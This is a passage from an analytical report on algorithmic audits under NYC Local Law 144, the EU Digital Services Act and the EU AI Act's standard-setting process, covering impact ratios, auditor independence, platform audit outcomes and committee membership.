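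The dispute was mainly over the definition of the software the law covers. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) analysed 46 public comments on the second draft of the rules. Civil society groups often asked the city to drop the "substantially assist" test, because employers could use it to declare themselves exempt. Industry wanted to keep the test, and the city did. The restrictive wording was already in the draft, published as *Proposed Rule Amendments* (NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, 2022). The final version widened the definition of machine learning, but that makes little difference to an employer that can avoid the law by giving the software less weight.

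Law firms quickly turned the definition into a procedure. Morgan Lewis' *New York City Issues Final Rule on AI Bias Law* (2023) advised employers to have counsel find out which tools their recruiters used, and then to determine whether the law covered each one. The question of an auditor came only after that. Fisher Phillips' *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes* says more simply that employers aren't covered as long as human managers play the predominant role. This is a little more generous to employers than the rule, which still applies to the first employer above even though human interviews have 60% of the weight there. But a busy personnel manager will tend to remember this kind of shorthand, and Edelman's theory would predict that it becomes the law's working meaning.

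### The impact ratio

The auditor first works out a selection rate for each group, which is the share of its applicants whom the tool moves forward. Then:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most-selected group.

If 50 of 100 men advance and 40 of 100 women do, the women's impact ratio is 40% ÷ 50%, or 0.80. The auditor repeats this for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations such as Black women.

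Federal agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 doesn't adopt this rule of thumb, known as the "four-fifths rule," or set any other passing mark. It allows an employer whose tool scores 0.4 to publish the result and keep using the tool, though federal and state discrimination law still applies.

The ratio is unstable for small groups. In one of the department's worked examples, 7 of 17 Native American women advance, giving a ratio of 0.79. If one more had advanced, the ratio would have been 0.90. The rules therefore let auditors omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In the audits that Wright and colleagues collected, auditors used this exception to omit 20% of the ratios, mostly for Indigenous groups.

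Many tools give each candidate a score instead of a yes or no. For these, the auditor finds the median score of the whole sample, calculates the share of each group that scored above it, and divides each share by the largest one. In the department's example, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit". 54.3% of men and 44.7% of women scored above the median, so the women's ratio is 0.82. Among Asian women the share was 25%, compared with 75% in the top groups, so their ratio is 0.33.

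A ratio based on the median score can miss disparities in who gets selected. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The published ratio is 1.0, meaning the two groups have equal rates. If the employer interviews only the top 20 candidates, and 15 of them are men, the ratio of women's to men's selection rates is 0.33. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) criticise the law's measures for this kind of mismatch with how employers use the tools.

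Missing data is a bigger problem, because many applicants don't state their race or sex. The auditor must report how many people this affects but leaves them out of the calculation. To see how much that could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the highest and lowest selection rates a group could have if every unknown applicant belonged to it. With *s* known members selected out of *n*, and *x* applicants unknown, the true rate lies between

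*s* ÷ (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) ÷ (*n* + *x*).

In the first example, the tool might have assessed 50 people of unknown sex as well as the 100 men and 100 women. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 40 ÷ 150, or about 27%, and their ratio would fall from 0.80 to 0.53. If all 50 were women and the tool selected them, the women's rate would be 60%, higher than the men's.

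Of the 116 audits that Gerchick and colleagues examined, 83% lacked race or sex data for some applicants, and several lacked it for more applicants than they had it for. Where the calculation was possible, 70% of the ratios could have been below the usual threshold of 0.8 if the unknown applicants all belonged to one group, which the researchers admit is unlikely. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure was 28%, which still leaves a lot of uncertainty.

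### Searching for the audits

Wright and colleagues recruited 155 students at Cornell University to look for audits the way a job seeker might. Between October 24 and November 9, 2023, the students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, and only 11 employers had posted both. Among the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

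These figures don't give a compliance rate for the city. The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell graduates. The researchers also added employers whose audits they already knew about, which probably raised the count. The students didn't apply for jobs, so they couldn't see notices that employers emailed to applicants.

An even bigger obstacle is that nobody outside a company knows whether it has a covered tool. An employer with no posted audit may not use such software, may have decided that the law doesn't cover it, or may never have heard of the law. It may still be looking for an auditor, or it may be withholding an audit. It may also have sent its notices privately or put the documents somewhere the students didn't look. Some of these would be violations and others would be legal. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider can count the employers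 that comply but not the ones that don't. When they emailed the companies, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law didn't apply to them.

The published results looked good, with only nine of the 386 impact ratios below 0.8. That may be because employers with bad results didn't publish. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that many, perhaps most, tools on the market fall below 0.8. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues found one employer that had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the study began, though they couldn't establish why.

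An employer has reason to hide a bad audit, because posting it satisfies the city but gives evidence to federal regulators and to rejected applicants who might sue. Wright and colleagues suggest that lawyers may advise clients that breaking the city's law is the smaller risk. Legal privilege may also help an employer keep an unpublished audit out of court.

Gerchick and colleagues searched for longer, from July 2023 to November 2024, and found 44 reports containing 116 audits. In 53% of those audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. A single audit can contain more than 20 ratios and counts toward the 53% if even one is that low, so this finding is consistent with the earlier count. It also shows that some companies publish unflattering results. But the researchers found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, while an industry report found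 that over 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. Much of that software probably falls outside the law, but nobody knows how much.

### What the auditors decide

Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other specialists between July 2023 and January 2024. The sample is small, and several people who had signed public audits declined to take part. Auditors also have a commercial interest in a broader law. Even so, some of what they said reflected badly on their own trade.

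One auditor explained how easily someone acting in bad faith could pick rows from a client's data that "would give stellar results". Others said auditors still guessed applicants' race or sex from their names, although the city prohibits this. One client had no data on gender and assumed a 50/50 split because the American population is roughly half male and half female. Some employers had another department do the audit and called it independent, which seems to conflict with the ban on auditors who work for the employer.

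The law placed no duties on software vendors, so employers and their auditors had to persuade them to hand over data. Confidentiality agreements often made this harder. One auditor described having to be "kind of aggressive" with a vendor.

Many of the auditors also sold other services, such as help preparing for an audit or reducing bias afterwards, and two said this work paid better than the audit. Sarbanes–Oxley would forbid some of these combinations in financial auditing. The New York rules have no comparable list of banned services, and interviewees disagreed about whether an auditor who gives advice is still independent.

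The rules leave auditors a lot of choice. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, a 2024 paper on AI auditing, points out that they don't specify how the auditor gets access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. An audit can pool data from several employers that use the same tool, and an employer using the tool for the first time can rely on an audit that contains none of its own data. If there isn't enough real data, auditors can use test data. Gerchick and colleagues found one audit that used randomly generated applicant scores, which can't show how the tool treats real people.

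Auditors used different comparison groups to calculate impact ratios. The rules require dividing each group's rate by the highest group's rate, so no ratio should exceed 1, but 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1. A regulator could have caught this by checking the arithmetic, but the city had no central collection of audits.

### The state checks the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the city's enforcement. The audit covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI sells bias audits under the law, so it stands to gain from tougher enforcement.

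The city reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance that the city had missed, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), and made 13 recommendations. The state didn't prove that any of the companies had broken the law, and some companies may account for more than one of the 17 instances. But a few borderline cases can't explain so large a gap.

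The comptroller's announcement, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, said the department had particular trouble when employers didn't disclose their use of AI or post a bias audit. Those employers are the most important ones to find under a law based on disclosure, but a complaint system was bound to struggle to find them because applicants who get no notice seldom know they have anything to complain about. DLA Piper told its clients in *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) that the comptroller's audit called enforcement "ineffective" and also criticised the department's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews.

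The threat of fines was weak. Wright and colleagues put the largest possible fine for one continuing violation at $547,500 a year. If the city catches one violation in 17, a rough estimate of the expected fine for disclosing nothing is $32,000 a year, and even that assumes the city investigates the company and imposes the maximum fine. A single discrimination lawsuit could easily cost more.

The city has become more interested in enforcement since then. Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, took over the department at the start of 2026 with a larger budget and a new data analysis division. His AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). In November WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advised companies to inventory their automated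 hiring tools. No fines under Local Law 144 or changes to its rules appear to have followed yet. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

Federal policy has moved the other way. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) describes a June 2026 federal memo arguing that enforcement against disparate impact, meaning unequal results without proof of intent, contradicts the main federal law on employment discrimination. If federal agencies act on the memo, publishing a low impact ratio will be less risky and more employers might post their audits, but fewer people will be able to do anything about a bad result. Private lawsuits remain a threat, including cases against the vendors Workday and Eightfold AI.

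### Is a narrow law better than none?

One of the auditors whom Groves and colleagues interviewed compared the law to a first pancake, which always comes out badly but has to be made before the better ones. The comparison has some merit, since employers had no general duty to publish such figures before 2023, and by late 2024 at least 11 firms had produced audits under the law. Gerchick and colleagues could expose the random scores and the faulty ratios only because employers had to put their results online and some vendors chose to.

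The law may also have changed what some employers do. One company told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using these tools for jobs in New York, and Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reported that others had backed away from them even without enforcement. Wright and colleagues think the law is most likely to do good by making employers stop and discuss whether they need such software. Applicants may not be better off when employers drop it, because human recruiters discriminate too and employers don't have to publish impact ratios for their decisions.

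The definition of a covered tool is harder to excuse as a first attempt's mistake, because commenters warned the city before the rules were final that employers would use it to exempt themselves. It also damages the public record, the law's best achievement, because nobody can tell whether the published audits are typical of the tools in use. Wright and colleagues propose covering any tool that reduces applicants' data to a score or ranking, however much weight the employer claims to give it, and sending every audit to a common repository. The audits would still be imperfect, but a missing audit would be evidence of a violation.

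## Audits of large platforms under the EU Digital Services Act

Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on online platforms, the European Commission publishes a list of the services that need an audit. In New York, by contrast, outsiders couldn't tell which employers were supposed to have one. The DSA list covers platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population, and includes Facebook, TikTok, Amazon and Google Search. In August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT as a search engine (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026). ChatGPT's extra duties, which include the same audits, begin at the end of December, according to *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (Rijo, 2026).

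The Act's most ambitious duties concern "systemic risks". Article 34 requires each listed service to assess every year how its design and algorithms could spread illegal content or harm elections, children, public health or fundamental rights. The assessment must cover its recommender system, the algorithm that picks which posts, videos or products a user sees. Article 35 requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against those risks. Under Article 37, the service must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it met these duties, so for systemic risk the auditor reviews the company's assessment of itself. The audit also covers dozens of narrower duties on content moderation, advertising and transparency, and any official codes of conduct the service has signed.

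### The rules for auditors

The platform chooses and pays the auditor, and must give it access to data, staff, premises and algorithms. The auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor also can't have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous twelve months, though unrelated consulting doesn't disqualify it. It can audit the same platform for up to ten years in a row, compared with three years in Gujarat.

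*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which the European Commission adopted in October 2023, sets out how the auditor should work. The auditor must reach "reasonable assurance", a high but not absolute level of confidence that the platform complied. Under the weaker "limited assurance", an auditor only has to say that it found no sign of a breach. In *Beyond Self-Reporting*, a legal study of the first 19 audit reports, Zornetta (2026) finds few precedents for applying reasonable assurance to anything as hard to measure as a company's handling of social risks.

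The regulation also requires auditors to manage "audit risk", the chance that they reach a wrong conclusion. This risk depends on how hard a duty is to comply with, how likely the platform's own controls are to miss a breach, and how likely the auditor's tests are to miss it. If the controls are weak, the auditor should examine more cases itself.

The auditor reaches a conclusion on each duty, which can be positive, positive with comments, or negative, and must explain any failure to reach one. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. If the overall opinion isn't positive, the platform has a month to write an "audit implementation report", in which it adopts each recommendation or justifies an alternative. According to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the platform must publish the audit within three months of its completion but can remove confidential material.

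A platform that breaks the Act can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, but the Act sets no fine for an auditor who wrongly passes that platform.

### Who audited whom

The first reports came out in November 2024. EY audited ten of the 19 services: Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Snapchat, Apple's App Store and five Google services, including YouTube. Deloitte audited Bing, Booking.com, LinkedIn and Zalando, and KPMG audited Amazon, AliExpress and TikTok. Of the other two, X hired FTI Consulting and Wikipedia hired Holistic AI, a specialist AI auditor.

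Zornetta argues that the law contributed to this concentration by requiring auditors to be independent and to have expertise in risk management, technology and social harms. She doubts that accounting firms have the skills to judge content moderation, and notes that many of them already did business with the platforms they audited.

In the second round, published in November 2025, 17 of the original 19 services kept their auditors, as Albert (2025) reports in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*. The exceptions were AliExpress and X, which replaced FTI with the accounting firm BDO. Some newly listed services published their first audits. Temu and the pornography site XNXX had not published one by December 2025, according to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). The third round was still incomplete on December 1, 2026.

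X's switch of auditors is the clearest example of the problem with letting a company pick its auditor. FTI had given X several negative conclusions, including two on systemic risk. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, arguing that the Commission was still investigating and might interpret the law differently. It then hired a firm that, as Albert points out, it could expect to give no opinion on duties under investigation. The switch alone doesn't prove that X was punishing FTI, since the Act doesn't require a platform to keep its auditor and regular rotation can be healthy. But other auditors will have noticed that X replaced the strictest of them.

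### How vague duties became tests

When a user complains that Facebook wrongly removed a post, the Act requires Facebook to tell the user its decision "without undue delay". An auditor can't test this without deciding how long is too long. In the first round of audits, EY used Facebook's own limit of 72 hours.

The Act also requires platforms to suspend people who "frequently" post clearly illegal content, for a "reasonable" period. Facebook's penalties began at seven violations in a year, when it blocked the user's access to some functions or regions for 24 hours.

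In *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, Holznagel (2025) found these figures in EY's report. The paper describes the penalty as a "geo-block", meaning it applies only in certain places, and calls the threshold surprisingly friendly to offenders.

EY didn't say whether either definition was good enough. Its contract with Meta, Facebook's owner, ruled out opinions on legal interpretation and left ambiguous terms for Meta to define. Holznagel found no place in the Facebook audit where EY rejected Meta's reading of the law. Claire Pershan of the Mozilla Foundation had warned in 2023 that companies would be supplying the "answer key" for their own audits.

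As a result, the audit mostly checked whether the company had kept its own promises. For example, Article 38 requires platforms to offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling the user. Campaigners complained that this option didn't stay switched on in Facebook and Instagram. EY didn't raise the issue, and Holznagel suspects this was because EY had never worked out what an effective choice would require.

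In its YouTube audit, EY examined systemic risk by inspecting the scores that YouTube gave to the probability and severity of each risk, and the reasons for them. It also checked that the main factors in the recommender's code matched those on YouTube's public website. Neither check establishes whether the recommender pushes teenagers towards harmful videos. EY expressly gave no assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring" of YouTube's algorithms, partly because algorithms can be biased or fail to work as intended. KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements in their reports. Holznagel objects, persuasively, that these dangers are a reason to investigate the algorithms.

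FTI was more willing to set its own criteria. To decide whether X's terms of service were in plain language, it ran readability tests and said which benchmark it used. On systemic risk, it examined X's policy of leaving some borderline posts up but showing them to fewer people. X counted this policy only as a safeguard, but FTI expected X to consider the danger of leaving the posts up as well. X also claimed to have a separate assessment of risks from its use of data, but never gave it to FTI.

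Even so, FTI mostly criticised gaps in X's assessment and didn't measure the harm itself. Albert calls FTI's audit the exception in the first round but still worries that audits of this kind reward good paperwork.

### The pattern of opinions

The overall opinions are almost useless for comparing platforms because a single failure makes an opinion negative. In the first round, 18 of 19 services got an adverse or qualified overall report, according to *From regulation to reality*, an article by KPMG staff in Compact. In the second, KPMG counted 19 negative opinions among 23 services. Snapchat's was positive with comments, and only Stripchat, a pornography site, got a fully positive one. Facebook and Instagram got no overall opinion because the Commission was investigating them on so many points. BDO faced the same difficulty at X but gave a negative overall opinion, even though all its conclusions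 on individual duties were positive or positive with comments.

The conclusions on individual duties tell us more. KPMG's figures, which leave out duties on which the auditor reached no conclusion, improved between the two rounds:

| Conclusion on individual duties | First round (2024) | Second round (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

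KPMG audits platforms under the Act, so it has some interest in showing that the system works. The improvement could mean that platforms fixed their problems, but it could also come from the change in which services and auditors took part.

Auditors were harshest on duties that were simple to test. In the second round, 43% of services failed the duty to send people who report illegal content a timely decision and tell them how to contest it, which an auditor can check from messages and timestamps. Only 5% failed the duty to identify systemic risks, while 32% passed outright, 45% passed with comments and 18% got no conclusion. Platforms are probably not that much better at predicting their effects on society than at responding to reports, so the gap may partly reflect how hard the risk duty is to test.

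Wikipedia went from no negative conclusions to the highest share of any service, without changing auditors. KPMG's method may explain part of the change. Wikipedia's auditor gave one opinion per article of the Act, and KPMG applied it to every duty within that article, so one negative opinion could count several times.

### Auditors' opinions beside the Commission's findings

The best available test of these audits is to compare them with what the Commission found when it investigated the same duties. In the table, a preliminary finding means the Commission has set out its case, but the company can still reply or offer binding commitments.

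| Service and duty | Auditor's conclusion | Commission's position |
|---|---|---|
| X: researchers' access to public data | FTI, 2024: compliant | Breach; part of a €120 million fine, December 2025 |
| X: systemic risk | FTI, 2024: negative | Still investigating in December 2025 |
| AliExpress: systemic risk | KPMG, 2024: no conclusion | Breach; €550 million fine, July 2026 |
| Facebook: reporting illegal content, appeals, researchers' access | EY, 2024: no conclusion on key parts | Preliminary finding of breach, October 2025 |
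| TikTok: researchers' access | KPMG, 2024: no conclusion | Preliminary finding of breach, October 2025 |
| Temu: systemic risk | No published audit by December 2025 | Breach; €200 million fine, May 2026 |

FTI, X's auditor, and the Commission reached opposite conclusions about researchers' access to X's data. The Commission accused X of a breach in July 2024, a month before FTI finished its report. According to a press analysis that Zornetta cites, FTI based its favourable conclusion on a review of X's internal processes. Even the toughest auditor of the first round could therefore miss a violation by relying on the company's own account.

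In most of the other cases, the auditor gave no opinion to compare. EY reached no conclusion on 14 of Facebook's duties, and KPMG reached none on six of TikTok's and 19 of AliExpress's. They were following guidance from the European Contact Group, an industry body for large audit firms, which advised members to withhold conclusions in many cases where the Commission was investigating. The group argues that the Commission may hold important evidence that the auditor hasn't seen. Albert thinks the firms also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them.

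The argument has some merit, because "reasonable assurance" requires a high level of confidence. But an auditor can report what its own evidence shows without claiming to know everything the Commission knows, as FTI did on systemic risk at X. Holznagel adds that nothing in Article 37 allows auditors to skip duties under investigation, and that EY reported full cooperation from Facebook. The Commission hadn't formally addressed the practice by December 2025, when Albert wrote. If it continues, auditors will give no opinion on the duties that platforms are most likely to be breaking.

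KPMG reached no conclusion in 2024 on whether AliExpress had met its systemic-risk duties. The European Commission later fined the company for conduct up to at least June 2025 (Corder, 2026, *EU hits AliExpress with a record 550 million-euro fine*). AliExpress called the fine disproportionate and said it had invested heavily in assessing and reducing risks. An independent opinion from 2024 would have helped to test that claim and might have prompted improvements sooner.

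The Commission built its case against Temu on other evidence. The European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) lists Temu's risk assessments, its replies to questions, data from customs and market inspectors, and a mystery shopping exercise in which an independent testing organisation bought products for the Commission. A very high share of the chargers failed basic safety tests. Temu had relied on general information about online shopping in its risk assessment and seriously underestimated how often customers would encounter illegal goods.

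The testers were also outsiders, but the regulator hired them and they examined the products directly. An auditor could have bought and tested the same chargers, but Holznagel found no sign of large-scale testing of this kind in the first-round audits he read.

This comparison can't show how accurate the auditors were elsewhere, because the Commission investigates where it already suspects a breach and nobody has checked most of the auditors' positive conclusions. The Commission is also still issuing decisions, and in November 2026 it announced a further preliminary finding against TikTok (European Commission, 2026).

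### Who should write the criteria

During the consultation on the 2023 regulation, large audit firms argued that leaving auditors to define the criteria would make reports harder to compare and could undermine auditors' independence. One submission asked for limited rather than reasonable assurance. Fixed criteria and a lower standard of assurance would also reduce the firms' legal risk, but their point about comparability was right. After the first round of audits, Deloitte found that platforms had interpreted the same terms differently.

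The Commission replied that auditors needed flexibility to develop good practices. That made sense for a new law covering services as different as Wikipedia and Amazon. Two years later, however, KPMG still attributed the many comments on systemic risk to the "broad and subjective interpretation" of the duties and asked for more guidance.

The Commission did publish guidelines on one subject, the protection of children, in July 2025. Under them, high-risk content requires age verification, and self-declared age isn't enough. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, found that most companies now compare their child-protection measures with these guidelines, which they hadn't done the year before. Pornhub again refused to verify the age of all its users, arguing that this would endanger adults' privacy and drive people to less safe sites.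 Its auditor, FTI, rejected the argument and rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row.

Clear criteria probably make it easier for an auditor to give a negative opinion, although FTI was willing to do so before the guidelines existed. But Pornhub could fail the same test twice and continue as before unless the Commission acted.

There is still no comparable benchmark for systemic risk as a whole. *Click, Branch, Audit* (September 2026), which offers a decision-tree toolkit for assessing effects on fundamental rights, says that methods for systemic-risk assessments and audits are missing. Auditors can take part of a benchmark from the Temu decision, namely the requirements that a risk assessment use evidence about the service itself, estimate realistically how often users encounter harm, and examine how recommender systems and paid influencers could make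 that harm worse.

The decisions against Temu and AliExpress also give the Commission more control over their next audits. After finding a breach, it can require an action plan, which under Article 75 of the Act must include an independent audit and name the auditor and the method. The Commission then decides whether the plan is good enough. It has no such say over the auditor or method in the ordinary yearly audit. Platforms already pay the Commission an annual supervisory fee. If EU legislators let it use some of that money to hire the auditors itself, a platform could no longer replace an auditor for being too strict.

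## Private standard-setters and certifiers under the EU AI Act

Auditors of large platforms had to interpret vague duties themselves. Under the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, private standards bodies are supposed to do this before the duties take effect. These bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are associations of national standards organisations such as Germany's DIN and France's AFNOR. They have long written safety standards for physical products such as toys and medical devices, and are now writing them for software that ranks job applicants or helps decide who gets a loan.

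### From a law to a standard

The Act puts its heaviest duties on providers of "high-risk" AI systems, meaning the companies that develop them or sell them under their own name. Some of these systems stand alone, such as software that marks exams or screens asylum claims. Others are parts of products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices. Articles 9 to 15 set broad requirements for areas such as risk management, data and human oversight. Article 14, for instance, requires that people be able to oversee a system effectively while it is in use, but it doesn't specify how much time a person should get to review each decision.

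The EU has left details of this kind to standards bodies since 1985. The European Commission described the process in a February 2026 letter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions:

1. The Commission asks the standards bodies for a standard. It first asked for AI standards in 2023 and amended the request in 2025.
2. A committee of experts writes a draft. For AI this is JTC 21, which CEN and CENELEC set up in 2021.
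3. The national standards organisations collect public comments on the draft, in a stage called the enquiry, and then normally hold a final vote.
4. The Commission checks the finished standard against the Act. If it is satisfied, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

A company that follows a cited standard, usually called a harmonised standard, gets a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities must start by assuming that it meets the requirements the standard covers. Companies don't have to use a harmonised standard, but those that don't must show that their own methods satisfy the Act, and few will want to argue that from scratch. Authorities can still act against a system that turns out to be dangerous, but their case will be harder to make if the provider did everything in the standard.

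### How much risk is acceptable

Article 9, on risk management, requires a provider to reduce the risks from its system until what remains is "judged to be acceptable". The legislators left open how much risk is acceptable and who decides.

CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft standard that JTC 21 sent out for comment in May, requires providers to set their own objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Providers must then identify hazards, estimate the risk from each, test the system, add safeguards and compare the remaining risk with their criteria.

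Suppose two companies sell software that scores résumés. The first decides that an impact ratio below 0.9 for women is unacceptable, and the second sets the limit at 0.7. If both explain their choice, run the tests and keep the records, both could probably comply with the draft standard, although the second company's product might treat women much worse. Discrimination law would still apply to the second product. The draft also has an annex on setting criteria for fundamental rights, but the annex is "informative", which means it is advice and not a requirement.

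The committee took this approach from medicine. ISO 14971, the international standard on medical device risk, has almost the same sentence about acceptable risk in its opening section. A patient who accepts the risk of an implant also expects to benefit from it. With hiring software, the employer and the provider get most of the benefit, and the rejected applicant bears much of the risk, so it matters more who decides how much risk is acceptable.

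The draft also tells providers to take account of the "state of the art", which it defines as generally accepted good practice. A note adds that this needn't include the latest research. If most providers test for bias badly, bad testing could become the accepted practice. Edelman described a similar process in employment law.

The draft is stricter in other respects. It counts intentional misuse as foreseeable if predictable human behaviour could lead to it, so a provider can't blame users for every abuse of its system. It also covers risks to people's health, safety and rights, and expressly excludes risks to the company.

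There is a decent case for not setting a number, since a single threshold could hardly suit both exam marking and border control, and a committee of engineers and consultants has no mandate to choose one. Legislators could have set thresholds for particular uses but did not. Sebastian Hallensleben, the chair of JTC 21, told Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that tracks lobbying in Brussels, that standards bodies' focus on process "tends to make enforcement of an outcome harder". Checking a company against a standard like this one will mostly be a compliance audit, because the company has already judged what is adequate.

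The Commission could still object. Under its checklist for reviewing standards, requirements must be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and tests must be reproducible by others. A threshold chosen by the provider seems unlikely to meet the clarity requirement.

### Who sits on JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of the committee's members, and their code of conduct bars participants from revealing one another's identity or employer. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) identified 143 people by searching LinkedIn for those who mentioned JTC 21 and adding others named as members in colleagues' posts or conference profiles. Companies employed 54 of them and consultancies 24, together 55% of the total. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society. Microsoft and IBM each had four current employees on the list, though more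 than half of the company representatives worked for European firms.

The list is incomplete, since the Commission told the group that more than 200 experts took part. It also depends on what people write about themselves. This may well overstate the share of consultants, who have more to gain than civil servants from advertising their committee work, though Corporate Europe Observatory sees no reason to think it biases the count.

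The European Commission cites a survey that suggests the opposite. A JTC 21 task group sent the experts a questionnaire in March 2025, and the results showed that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The letter gives no response rate, and the results are on a platform closed to the public. The two counts may also classify consultants differently. A self-employed consultant could easily tick "independent" in a survey, while the campaigners would count the same person as industry.

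CEN and CENELEC answered the Ombudsman's questions in an annex to the Commission's letter, but gave no membership figures there either. They cited their rule that working documents shouldn't leave the organisations involved. They also said they had done more for AI than their usual practice, with a public website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter on inclusiveness with about 500 subscribers.

The number of members probably matters less than who has time to do the work. An official on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people followed its work closely and at most five wrote the text. A multinational can join the national standards organisation of every country where it has an office. One veteran of AI standards described people from seven countries who said much the same thing and turned out to have the same line manager. These accounts fit Büthe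 and Mattli's finding that early and well-organised participants do best in standard-setting.

Groups that represent consumers, workers, small businesses and the environment have a right to take part, but only the national organisations can vote. The EU gives each group between €366,000 and €1.65 million a year for all its work on standards, not just AI. The groups have some influence. The small-business group chairs the working group for the risk management standard, and the European consumer group ANEC contributed to the first finished standard from the start, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026).

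The big American companies also lost the committee's best-documented dispute. They wanted to reuse ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for managing AI, but the Commission ruled it unsuitable because it deals mainly with risks to the organisation that applies it. Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said the dispute held up work on quality management for over a year.

The Commission could settle the matter because it had people who understood both documents. Seven of its officials are registered as observers on JTC 21. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems, including with the level of detail in the technical requirements. In other fields the Commission has paid EY to assess draft standards, but it decided to review the AI standards itself. EY has its own people on JTC 21 and clients in the industry.

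### Late standards and later deadlines

In July 2026, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* announced the first standard written for the Act. The standard covers the quality management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and records a provider needs to comply. It became applicable on October 14, after the Commission published a decision on it in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

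The standards that deal more directly with harm are further behind. The drafts on risk management and on logging, transparency and human oversight went out for comment only in May. The catalogue entry for the second, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*, gives a publication date of May 30, 2027. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, a government site on standards, lists 18 publications from JTC 21 and 35 under development, though several of the finished ones are only technical reports.

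To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 to skip the final vote on an AI standard if the enquiry goes well. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) says that any comments from the enquiry will then be left for the next version. The Commission later assured the Ombudsman that anyone could comment on a draft during the enquiry, but this offers less reassurance if a standard can take legal effect before the committee deals with the comments.

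Legislators eventually postponed the deadlines through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, citing late standards and the slow creation of national systems for checking conformity. The regulation took effect on July 27, 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026), six days before the original deadline for most high-risk systems. The duties for high-risk systems now apply to stand-alone systems from December 2, 2027 and to AI in regulated products from August 2, 2028 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

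The Commission had wanted to link the dates when the obligations take effect to the readiness of the standards. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead, according to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a Council statement on the EU diplomatic service's website. The change was sensible because companies with a large say in the drafting could otherwise have postponed their own obligations by drafting slowly. Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees already suspected large companies of delaying the work on purpose.

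If a standard isn't ready in time, the duties will apply without it. Article 41 lets the Commission write "common specifications", which have the same legal effect as a harmonised standard. In February 2026 the Commission had no plans to do so and was considering guidance instead, though it said it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

### Which companies check themselves

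Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. In most cases the provider does this itself, without outside review.

| High-risk system | Who checks it before sale |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in fields such as hiring, education, credit and migration | The provider |
| Biometric systems, such as face recognition, if the provider fully applies cited standards | The provider, or a notified body if the provider prefers |
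| Biometric systems without cited standards, or where the provider applies them only in part | A notified body, or a public authority if the system is for police, immigration or asylum officials |
| AI in products such as medical devices | Whoever the law on that product requires, often a notified body |

Once the Commission has cited harmonised standards that cover all the requirements for biometric systems, a provider that follows them no longer needs an outside check. Companies on the committee are helping to write standards that could exempt them from that check.

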